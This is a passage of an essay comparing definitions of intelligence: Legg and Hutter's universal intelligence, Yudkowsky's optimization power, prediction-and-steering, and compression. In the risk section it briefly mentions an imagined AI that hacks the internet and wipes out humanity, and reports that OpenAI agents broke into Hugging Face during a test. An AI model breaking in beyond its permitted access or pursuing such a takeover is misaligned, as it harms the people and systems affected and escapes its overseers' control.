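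An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from doing nothing. It can't learn from experience that it is wrong, because while it does nothing, the world looks the same as it would without the punishment. Such an AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can on the ordinary measure. If the measure uses the peculiar machine instead, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter also show that the measure can be changed to give an ordinary AIXI a low score, by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first. AIXI then scores below 0.001, while other agents score above 0.999.

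In sequence prediction, a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors, because the predictor sees the next item whether or not its guess was right. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief about an untried action indefinitely.

One possible reply is that the peculiar machines are unnatural and the measure should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could depend on the machine. They suggested limiting its complexity, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer by stating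 a condition that any class of good machines would have to meet.

Another reply is to allow only machines whose programs are easy to translate to and from those of some standard machine. Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the standard. Their figures also suggest that the rule would exclude little. A machine that makes AIXI keep to a policy unless it expects a reward below 0.001 needs a translator of only about ten bits in one direction. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but it can still be short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

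One could also change the agent so that it explores more. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance eventually approaches the best available, whatever the reference machine. It does this by trying actions that, on its evidence, are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. The best available performance can also be very poor if the agent has already fallen into a trap that it cannot leave. More importantly, exploration improves the agent but doesn't change the measure, so somebody still has to choose weights before comparing two agents.

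In the previous section, GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4 whatever the weights, because it did at least as well on all ten abilities. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can have this kind of advantage over another across all computable environments. If one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in a different one. This is because, for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. So whenever two agents' rewards differ in any environment, either agent can rank higher, depending on the weights.

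This seriously weakens the claim that universal intelligence is an objective quantity. It is less of a problem for the informal definition, since everyday judgements also rely on a rough sense of which environments matter. Most people, for example, would ignore an environment that punishes every action except doing nothing. But that sense comes from knowledge of the actual world, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on it.

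### A definition that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's exact score, because the score depends on K. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, not designing a test for it. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would let it be compressed, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have built a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should keep the ideal definition and look for better tests of it.

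A test could approximate the score by generating many short programs at random, treating each as an environment, and averaging the agent's results. Because K can't be computed, testers could replace it with a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo already graded the questions in his C-Test, a set of letter puzzles, this way. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and a harder one has a complexity of 14. However, test-takers only fill in missing letters and never have to act in an environment.

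*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also calls the lack of computability the main difficulty, but argues that the score is still a continuous quantity that, given the right algorithms, improves in principle with more computing power and data. That is enough for the formula to guide theory. It is less clear that the formula meets Chen's demand that a test should predict success elsewhere, because most short random programs do not resemble an office or a kitchen.

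### The no-free-lunch objection

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) claim that the definition sets an impossible standard. They want AI researchers to aim for fast adaptation to useful tasks instead of generality. They appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997), which is roughly that every method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally. Suppose a method has to predict the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. If every continuation is equally likely, a one is as likely as a zero even after a million zeros, so no method can beat a coin toss.

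Legg and Hutter had answered this objection in their original paper. The theorem assumes that all problems have the same weight, but their formula gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A world that goes on producing zeros has a much shorter description than one that produces a million zeros and then some arbitrary string, so an agent that expects another zero will do better than chance.

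Goldfeder and colleagues also put the argument in terms of energy. An agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But an agent doesn't have to spread its energy evenly. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments carry 99.9% of the total weight, and the agent can concentrate on those. The weights in the real formula also have a finite sum, so some finite set of environments carries nearly all of it, though that set may be enormous.

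Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "Not Feasible" because no finite machine can do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The objection is stronger against anyone who treats universal intelligence as a target for engineers.

Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues consider him good only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time,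 memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Legg and Hutter had conceded much of this. They thought that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for dealing with the human senses. This is awkward for the definition, since Wang's first requirement was that an ordinary human being should count as intelligent, and it would be strange if a fairly simple program were more intelligent than a person.

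*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that no one would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system starts out knowing about roads, while AIXI would have to learn about them from scratch. The formula averages over countless worlds without roads, so it ranks AIXI far above the driving system. Whether this ranking is right depends on whether "a wide range of environments" should mean all computable environments or the ones that people and machines actually meet.

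### Learning speed, computing power and inner workings

The formula has no term for learning, but it gives fast learners higher scores wherever delay reduces their reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the reward halves each turn. An agent that takes five extra turns to start alternating gets only 1/32 of the reward it could have had. Other environments give no reward for the first thousand turns, so an agent loses nothing by learning slowly during them. Another might give a reward of 1 the first time the agent takes a certain action, no matter how long the agent takes to discover it.

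The formula can't separate learning from knowledge that the agent had at the start. An agent whose designer programmed it to alternate would get full marks in that environment without learning anything. Leike and Hutter give the extreme case, a table that lists AIXI's first moves for every possible history and does something arbitrary afterwards. If the table is long enough, it can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. This is Block's imaginary machine again. Legg and Hutter say that they would not mind, because they want a machine that succeeds in that many environments, however it works. In practice the table would be too large to build. If the agent could receive ten different signals each turn, covering 100 turns would take about 10^100 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A physical machine with a very high score would therefore have to learn.

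Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing power out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They also think a definition needn't mention resource limits if the real world imposes them anyway. But their formula doesn't include those limits. In it, the environment stays the same however long the agent takes to choose an action, whereas a person who takes too long to step out of the way of a bus gets hit.

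Another critic, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, thinks intelligence should now be defined by cognitive processes, such as planning and abstraction, rather than by behaviour. He thinks the behavioural definition was a sensible start when many researchers were reluctant to discuss general AI at all. But he would prefer a definition based on processes even if both definitions ranked every possible agent in the same order, because it would be more useful for thinking about advanced AI.

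Legg and Hutter hold that inner processes matter only if they affect performance. If understanding helps an agent succeed, the score already includes its effect, and if it never makes any difference, they see no practical reason to care about it. This argument depends on knowing the full score, but testers see an agent in a few hundred environments and have to guess about the rest. An agent that plans will probably cope with a new maze, while one that has memorized the old mazes probably won't, so evidence about how an agent works can be more informative than another test result.

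Defining intelligence by behaviour also makes it true by definition that more intelligent agents succeed more on average. Suppose people trust a simple-minded negotiator because she is plainly incapable of deceiving them, so she gets better deals than a cleverer rival. If her simple-mindedness made her more successful in most environments, she would count as the more intelligent of the two. Ngo accepts this consequence, arguing that a trait that makes agents less successful across the board does not make them more intelligent. But someone investigating whether cleverness leads to success needs a definition that leaves the question open.

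Ngo's proposal relies on planning and abstraction, which also need definitions. Legg and Hutter complained that Terman's "abstract thinking" only shifts the problem of definition in this way. A list of human processes might also exclude a machine that succeeds in an unfamiliar way.

### The five cases

The chess program Deep Blue gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below the basic learner with its table of rewards because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. They add that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

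How natural selection scores depends on what counts as the agent. The formula sets no conditions on an agent's inner workings, so an agent doesn't need a brain or foresight. A programmer could write an agent that tries random variations of a strategy and keeps the ones that earn more reward. It would probably score higher than an agent that acts at random, but it would waste many turns on useless variations and so earn less than faster learners. Evolution on Earth is harder to score because nobody can move it to another environment to see how it does.

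The woman with the billion dollars can now get much more done in this environment, but her score is the same as before. The formula compares agents in the same environments, and her money is part of the environment.

Playing a new game legally raises the pupil's score, and needing only one demonstration raises it further if a slower start would have reduced her reward. The formula doesn't measure how much knowing other games helped her. One game is only one term in the sum, so her score depends mostly on how she would do in other environments. She would almost certainly score higher than the chess program, because she can pick up simple patterns in many situations where it can do nothing.

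The frontier language model counts as an agent if its replies are treated as actions. This definition doesn't penalize it for the vast amount of text it was trained on or the electricity it uses, so the complaint about "hugely overparameterized capability" doesn't apply. Its knowledge of law or medicine adds less to its score than one might expect, because environments where such knowledge is useful take a long program to describe and therefore have tiny weights. Most of its score would come from finding the pattern in short, unfamiliar games unrelated to human life.

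## Intelligence as optimization power

Intelligence, defined as optimization power, is a mind's ability to steer the world into states that it prefers and that would otherwise be extremely unlikely. The main thing to explain under this definition is that some minds can do this, and that humans do it far more than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees make simple tools, but people have built boats, dams and nuclear power stations, none of which would come about by chance.

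Optimization power is the most common definition of intelligence among rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates it with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Randomly rearranging those atoms, as fast as physics allows, would take many times the age of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon, whereas Toyota produces working cars because its designers aim to.

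One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that much of this ability isn't in any one person's head. With a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, the reader might be able to build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could make a wooden bicycle at best. Yudkowsky replied that this is one reason he speaks of "optimization processes", since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore exist because individual humans are smarter, or mainly because humans can accumulate knowledge. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) outlines a later report in which Yudkowsky took up the question of how much each contributes.

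### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky's measure needs two inputs: the agent's ranking of outcomes from best to worst, and a way of counting outcomes. The question is then what share of all the possible outcomes would have been at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power:

optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

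Suppose a machine has ten switches, which allow 1,024 settings, and an agent leaves them in the setting it ranks fourth. Four settings, including that one, are at least as good, so the agent has exerted log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits of optimization. The best setting would have counted as 10 bits, the one ranked 512th as 1 bit, and the worst as none. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so 20 bits, which would require a larger set of outcomes, corresponds to a fraction of about one in a million.

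A single result can be lucky. Someone who flips the switches blindly has one chance in 256 of scoring 8 bits or more, and will score about 1.4 bits on average. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a second essay by Yudkowsky from 2008, proposed averaging over the results an agent can be expected to produce. Averaging also avoids rewarding repetition. Bits from separate tasks add up, so a robot that solves a puzzle with eight possible states earns 3 bits the first time and 6 bits in total if it solves the puzzle again, although it has not become more powerful. Richard Kennaway, another LessWrong commenter, suggested in 2012 that the measure should be bits per second, but then objected to his own suggestion because running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent (*[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*).

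Simple counting works only if every outcome is equally likely when nobody is steering. Yudkowsky therefore allows each outcome to be weighted by its probability without optimization. If the switches are loose and fall into one of the four best settings by themselves half the time, reaching those settings takes only 1 bit of optimization.

Outside such examples, people seldom agree on a list of outcomes, let alone on their weights. If an evaluator adds another 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, all of them terrible, the agent with 8 bits now has 9 for the same result. A commenter, Tim Tyler, objected that the size of the search space often has little to do with the problem. Someone looking for a short program that prints the human genome, for instance, probably has the same task whether the search covers programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten.

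The score also depends on how outcomes are ranked. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. It might vaporize the coin and then build enormous machines to check that the coin was gone, but it would score only about 1 bit, because half of the outcomes already met its goal.

Later writers tried to fix the measure by accounting for how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) considers measuring the value of every outcome relative to the worst one. But adding a bad enough outcome, even one that can never happen, can then make the score arbitrarily low.

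### Working out what an agent wants

Another difficulty, raised by the economist Robin Hanson, is that any behaviour can count as successful optimization if an observer is free to invent the preferences. After thirty coin tosses, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence of heads and tails, and credit that mind with 30 bits of optimization power.

Yudkowsky's answer uses description length. A system can sensibly be said to have a goal if stating the goal, and how good the system is at reaching it, shortens the description of what the system does. Naming the sequence of tosses as a goal takes about 30 bits, the same as listing the tosses, so the hidden mind explains nothing. Suppose, by contrast, that it takes 100 bits to say that a chess program wants to win and is very good at it, and that knowing this saves 2 bits in describing the result of each game. After 50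 games the savings equal the original 100 bits, and each further game saves another 2.

Even a short description does not always justify talk of goals. If a coin always lands heads, it is enough to say so. Yudkowsky thinks talk of goals is useful when people can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there. Someone playing against Deep Blue could be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. By contrast, people normally cannot predict where billiard balls will come to rest without working out each collision.

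### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky does not equate intelligence with optimization power. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two conditions.

The definition must include efficiency because, as Tyler pointed out, if time and the number of attempts don't matter, the best way to find a good outcome is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, including time, computing power and memory.

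The cross-domain condition excludes specialists. *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* (2008), a blog post that draws heavily on Yudkowsky's work, compares bees, which build hives but not dams, and beavers, which build dams but not hives, with a human, who can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. A tiger steers events well within its own domain. It follows a man who runs, and waits under the tree if he climbs one. But it has no defense against poisoned meat, because nothing in its evolution or experience prepared it for that.

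Natural selection easily meets the cross-domain condition, having produced wings, snake venom and brains, but it fails on efficiency. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky says it has had 3.85 billion years and about 10^44 experiments, and that human engineers with the same time and opportunities would make things far superior to anything in biology. Engineers still can't build a self-reproducing machine the size of a butterfly, but after only about four hundred years of modern science, people already have rockets and transistors, which evolution never produced.

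### The criteria behind the definition

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also lists what Yudkowsky wants from a definition of intelligence:

1. It should separate function from form. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone to build an aeroplane. He thinks that the Turing test, which a machine passes by being indistinguishable from a person in conversation, is unhelpful in the same way.
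2. It should be quantitative. An aircraft designer has to know how much lift a wing produces, as well as whether the aircraft left the ground.
3. It should not be tied to one species. IQ tests are, and Yudkowsky compares using them on machines to the Wright brothers judging their aircraft by a "Fly-Q" test standardized on pigeons.
4. It should allow comparisons between minds that want different things. The average value an agent puts on its results won't do, because the units are arbitrary. Multiplying all the values by five changes nothing about the agent.
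5. An observer should be able to apply it without knowing in advance what the agent wants.
6. It should give credit for creative shortcuts. In real life, nothing physically prevents a chess player from plucking the opponent's queen off the board.
7. Ideally, a practical test could measure it.
8. It should fit the clear cases. Something that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star should score very high, while something that has hands, wants a wooden wagon and can't build one should not.

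Yudkowsky gives up the seventh criterion because a practical test has to limit what the test-taker may do, while the sixth criterion rewards finding a way around such limits. He admits that nobody can calculate optimization power exactly for a real problem, and treats it as an ideal that practical methods can approximate. Legg and Hutter made the same choice for universal intelligence. Chen would reject both definitions because he requires a test that people can run.

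The measure in bits does well on the third and fourth criteria. Two agents with opposite goals can each score 8 bits in the same situation, because each agent's result is scored against its own ranking of outcomes. The fifth criterion is harder to satisfy, because an observer has to use some of the evidence to infer the agent's goal before using the rest to judge how well the agent pursues it.

### MIRI's working definition

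MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, adopted efficient cross-domain optimization as its working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). MIRI added a condition about resources to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. If two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be acting more intelligently.

MIRI calls the definition imprecise but defends using it, by analogy with self-driving cars. People have argued since the 1930s about what counts as one. When a car drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States in 1995, engineers could see that this was progress without settling whether the car qualified. MIRI suggests making its definition more precise by fixing a standard set of preferences and environments, with a penalty for using resources. The set could favour tasks that matter to people, such as doing science. This would avoid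 some of the strange results of averaging over all computable environments, but someone would have to choose the set.

### Prediction and steering

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes intelligence as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what one will observe, and steering is bringing about a chosen outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, in the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn some other kind of energy into motion. Similarly, "an intelligent device is anything that does intelligence's work."

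The two kinds of work differ in how much good performers have to agree. Predictions can be checked against what happens, so minds that start with the same information and get better at predicting will come to predict much the same things. A scoring rule can reward this improvement, but it has to be chosen carefully. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue and a 20% chance that it is grey, and its score is the probability it gave to the true colour. It scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average if it reports its real opinion, but 0.8 on average if it claims to be certain of blue, so the rule rewards false confidence. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, because an AI that gives the true colour a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty.

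Nothing similar settles where a mind should steer. For example, two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war can want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training an AI to be more capable will improve its predictions but will not automatically make it steer where people want. Their inference relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

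Prediction and steering can't always be separated in practice. Predicting the result of a physical experiment may require steering, such as developing a new theory, building the equipment needed to do so, and changing the plan if the magnets are too weak. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore doubt that anyone could make a superintelligence safe by having it only predict.

The newer version is easier to apply because it doesn't require dividing bits by resources. It is also less exact, because the supplement has a formula for scoring predictions but none for scoring steering. Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on the word "intelligence" and are happy for people to define it differently in other contexts.

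### Easy problems with high scores

A commenter named Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks. In the first, a program has to output ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits differ. In the second, it has to output ten million bits that make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Only two sequences solve the first task, all zeros and all ones, so solving it takes log₂(2^10,000,000 / 2) = 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Vastly more sequences are pleasant songs, and if there were 2^1,000,000 of them, composing one would take 9,000,000 bits. The measure therefore scores printing zeros, which any beginner can program in a few lines, above composing a pleasant song.

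In his reply under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it, without noticing the mental work of finding it. A searcher who could only submit sequences to a sealed box and learn whether each one passed would find the song first. Another commenter added that this depends on the box's feedback. If the box also reported how close each attempt was, the searcher could correct the sequence bit by bit, and the first task would become much easier than the song.

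Shane Legg raised a more general version of the objection in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is very easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, and a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slope is absent or misleading. A simple program on modest hardware could therefore score a huge number of bits without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

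Yudkowsky responded by distinguishing how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. To a sufficiently brilliant programmer, writing Deep Blue would feel as easy as adding up a list of numbers, but Deep Blue would steer chess games just as effectively. He thinks a similar confusion explains why people said AI had made no progress. They gave machines no credit for solutions that seemed obvious to a human.

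This is a good defence of optimization power as a measure of results, but it doesn't justify the step to intelligence, because dividing by resources makes Toby's example worse. A computer needs almost no resources to print ten million zeros, so the program scores even higher on efficiency than on power. Only the cross-domain condition stops the program from counting as highly intelligent, and Yudkowsky gives no formula for that condition.

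### Dividing by resources

Hanson's main complaint was that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense." He recommended what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a particular task for every combination of inputs and features. A bakery's production function would show how many loaves it can bake with a given number of ovens and bakers. A second oven might double the output of a bakery with idle staff and add nothing to one with a single overworked baker, so "loaves per unit of resources" is of little use to the owner. Minds may be similar. One commenter doubted that a human mind could use ten times as much memory.

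Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that dividing optimization power by resources was naive. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Random guessing takes about a trillion guesses to reach 40 bits, because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, and about a trillion times as many to reach 80 bits. A mind that reaches 80 bits with only twice the resources must therefore be doing something much cleverer than guessing.

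But he didn't think production functions solved the problem. They work best when inputs and outputs come in interchangeable units, such as loaves of bread. A second copy of a computer file is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first, and no two essays are interchangeable. Economists can add up unlike things by their market prices, but those prices come from people who have already judged what things are worth, so nobody can take them for granted when asking how intelligent the entire economy is.

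Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering. One mind would then rank above another if it got better results with the same resources, but neither would rank above the other if one got better results and also used more resources.

That concession affects his favourite comparison, between natural selection and human engineers. Natural selection has made butterflies, which engineers can't make, but it has used far more time and material, so the partial ordering does not rank the two on what they have achieved. Yudkowsky ranks engineers higher by imagining what they could do with 3.85 billion years. He is probably right, given how much engineers have done in a few centuries, but he is forecasting the result rather than measuring it.

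### Wealth, authority and a bank password

Money and authority also help people reach unlikely goals. A president can have a bridge built by signing a paper, and a rich person can hire the best engineers. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power. Another answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since the buyer of a phone uses the work of the engineers who designed it. That may explain why money is so useful, but buying the phone doesn't make the buyer smarter.

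A related complaint was that, if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his arms and legs immediately becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, not less intelligent, because intelligence is how efficiently one uses one's resources, and limbs are resources. Someone who could still get his way without limbs would have to be very intelligent. The same reasoning applies to an AI on a computer with no outside connection. It can't shape the world, but it may be no less intelligent than an identical AI with internet access.

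The reply works for money if we compare people with equal budgets, but it works less well for knowledge. In another reader's example, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more than Einstein, though he has no more money or authority than before, only a fact that Einstein doesn't know. Yudkowsky could count the password as a resource, but then education and everything else a person has learned would be resources too. If two people must be equal in all of that before we can compare them, the definition becomes a different one, mostly about the ability to learn and to reason about new problems.

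### Why the definition appeals to people who study risk

Several of these objections hardly matter to someone worried about what AI might do to the world. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that hacks into the internet, builds molecular machines and wipes out humanity. Anyone who says it was only mechanical and "not really intelligent" is, he writes, "still dead". An AI with very little ability to steer the future can't do much harm or much good, however rich its inner life. Because the definition concerns effects on the world, whatever process produces them, people can apply it to a machine before they agree on whether the machine understands or is conscious. It makes central the kind of behaviour that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described in August 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July.

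This argument depends only on optimization power, not on efficiency. An AI that wastes a data centre's worth of electricity is as dangerous as an efficient one that gets the same results. Counting money and network access also makes sense when assessing danger, since an AI that has them can do more damage than one that doesn't. The fact that wealth increases optimization power is an objection to defining intelligence this way, but it makes optimization power a better measure of threat.

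The measure is less useful for forecasting. An investigator can use it to score a break-in after the fact, but not to predict whether next year's system will manage a harder one, because that depends on how such systems acquire their abilities.

### Learning and data

Suppose two engineers design equally good bridges in the same time with the same tools, but one trained for ten years and the other read a single textbook. They have the same optimization power, and they are equally efficient if we count only the resources they used on the job. Most people would want to know how the second engineer learned enough from one textbook, but that question isn't central to this definition.

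Yudkowsky suggested a possible answer, which was to consider how much optimization had already gone into the system instead of dividing by resources. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* includes this alternative in its one-sentence summary of his view. Ten years of training would presumably count as prior optimization, but he never said how to convert lessons or examples into a number that could be compared with the bits achieved.

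The result also doesn't show how much an agent learned. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), the pseudonymous writer dr s argues that a single bit of information can make an unlimited difference to what an agent achieves. For example, a warehouse robot might have one button that makes it sort a million parcels perfectly, another that makes it throw them on the floor, and a light that shows which is which. An agent that sees the light receives one bit. By pressing the right button, it produces an arrangement that would practically never occur by chance, although the optimization is in the robot's design. A person who spent months learning where everything went and then sorted the parcels by hand would get the same score for the same result.

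### The five cases

The chess program has great optimization power within chess. Yudkowsky calls Deep Blue a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov, and it doesn't matter to him that the program never improves. But it can only play chess, so it isn't intelligent under the 2008 definition. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such a program steers in one narrow domain.

Natural selection counts as an optimization process because it favors whatever reproduces more efficiently. But when one gene variant beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, a population can cycle among them without optimizing anything. Where selection does have a direction, it works in a great many domains, but so wastefully that Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards.

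The woman with the billion dollars has much more optimization power than she had the day before, but whether her intelligence has changed depends on how we adjust for resources. Suppose she could previously achieve 20 bits with $10,000 and can now achieve 30 bits with $1 billion. Dividing bits by dollars implies that her intelligence fell by a factor of more than 60,000 overnight. Her intelligence is unchanged if we compare her with other people who have a billion dollars, or with her former self on the former budget. The partial ordering therefore gives a more sensible result than the division.

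The pupil earns a few bits for playing legally but not very well, far fewer than the chess program would earn at chess. Learning from a single demonstration helps her score only if demonstrations count as a resource, and it isn't clear that they do. She scores higher than the program mainly because she can also tie her shoes, find her way home and persuade her parents to buy her something.

The frontier language model works in a very wide range of domains, so it meets the cross-domain condition better than any earlier machine. Having learned from text doesn't reduce its optimization power, though it might reduce its efficiency if training counts as a resource. To score the model, an evaluator also has to choose a goal to attribute to it, usually whatever the user asked for. Its power then depends heavily on what it has access to. A model that can only answer questions affects the world through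 the people who read the answers, while the same model with a bank account and permission to run programs can do a great deal by itself. Under Yudkowsky's distinction, this access increases the model's power but not its intelligence.

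## Intelligence as prediction and compression

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Models trained mainly in this way became competent at translation, arithmetic and programming, although this stage includes no specific lessons in them. According to Penguin Random House's advertising for a book on the subject, this shocked some AI researchers.

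People who define intelligence as prediction take this as the main thing to explain, and they can explain it because predicting text well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. To continue the sentence "The train left at 9:40 and took two hours and fifty minutes, so it arrived at", a program that knows only which words tend to follow "at" has to spread its probability over every hour of the day, while one that can add will put most of it on 12:30.

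### Why prediction and compression are the same problem

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, recording that event takes −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

Suppose a weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, rain on an eighth and snow on an eighth. A two-bit code for each kind of weather uses 2 bits a day. If the station instead sends 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, it uses only 1.75 bits a day on average, the minimum for any unambiguous code. A mountain station where the frequencies of sun and snow are swapped would average 2.5 bits a day with the same code, but only 1.75 with a code suited to the mountain. The extra 0.75 bits come from using a code based on the wrong prediction of how often each kind of weather occurs.

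The number of bits needed to encode a longer text is the sum of the bits needed for each word. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the phrase has a probability of 1/64 and takes 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to turn the text into a file, which a recipient with the same model can decode. The first stage of a language model's training reduces this number of bits, so learning to predict text is learning to compress it. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), compressors that use the same type of neural network as language models need 0.85 bits for each eight-bit byte of Wikipedia, while the ordinary compression program gzip needs 2.58.

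Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. One method is to compress a passage with each possible next word appended and predict the word that adds least to the file size, but predictors built this way are poor compared with language models. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) offer a reason in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They prove that a good compressor yields an equally good predictor if it preserves order, so that texts that come earlier in the alphabet also get earlier codes. Their construction feeds random bits to the decompressor. A text with a ten-bit code comes out at least once in 1,024 tries on average, so texts with short codes get high probabilities. Because the codes are in order, all texts with the same beginning come from one unbroken range of random strings. A quick search finds the ends of the range, from which the program can calculate the probability of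 each next word. In the other direction, arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor that preserves order, and the code for a whole text is at most 2 bits longer than the predictor's probabilities imply.

Prediction and compression are equivalent for language models, but the equivalence can fail for compressors that don't preserve order. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Mazor and colleagues show that if they do exist, a fast program can compress some sources of data perfectly even though no fast program can predict them well.

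### Hutter's compression view

Marcus Hutter, who devised the formula for universal intelligence with Legg, offers a prize for compressing a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. Anyone who improves on the record by some percentage receives that percentage of €500,000. The record is about 110 megabytes, according to the contest's home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

In the contest's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter argues that better compression means better prediction, which an agent needs to act well. For instance, someone who recognizes a list of digits as the decimals of pi can both shorten the list and predict the digits that follow. He also prints a passage about web documents with twelve words missing. Matching patterns is enough to fill some of the gaps, but others require grammar, the idea of counting, or knowledge of markup languages. A reader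 who understands more can restore more of the missing words, so an editor can delete more without losing information.

Contestants have to count the size of their decompression program as well as the compressed file, because otherwise they could hide the text inside the program and reduce the file to nothing. The best entry therefore has to balance the length of its model of the text against the number of bits needed to correct the model's mistakes. Description length K is the limit on how small this total can get.

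One objection is that a program that makes zip files compresses text without understanding a word of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that such a program is also sensitive to structure, though only of a shallow kind, and concedes that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood." It compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress, but they get different predictive power from it. Shorthand shortens a page of planetary positions without helping anyone predict where Mars will be next month. This reply is reasonable, but it means that judging understanding requires looking at what a compressor can predict as well as how small it makes a file.

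### From bacteria to language models

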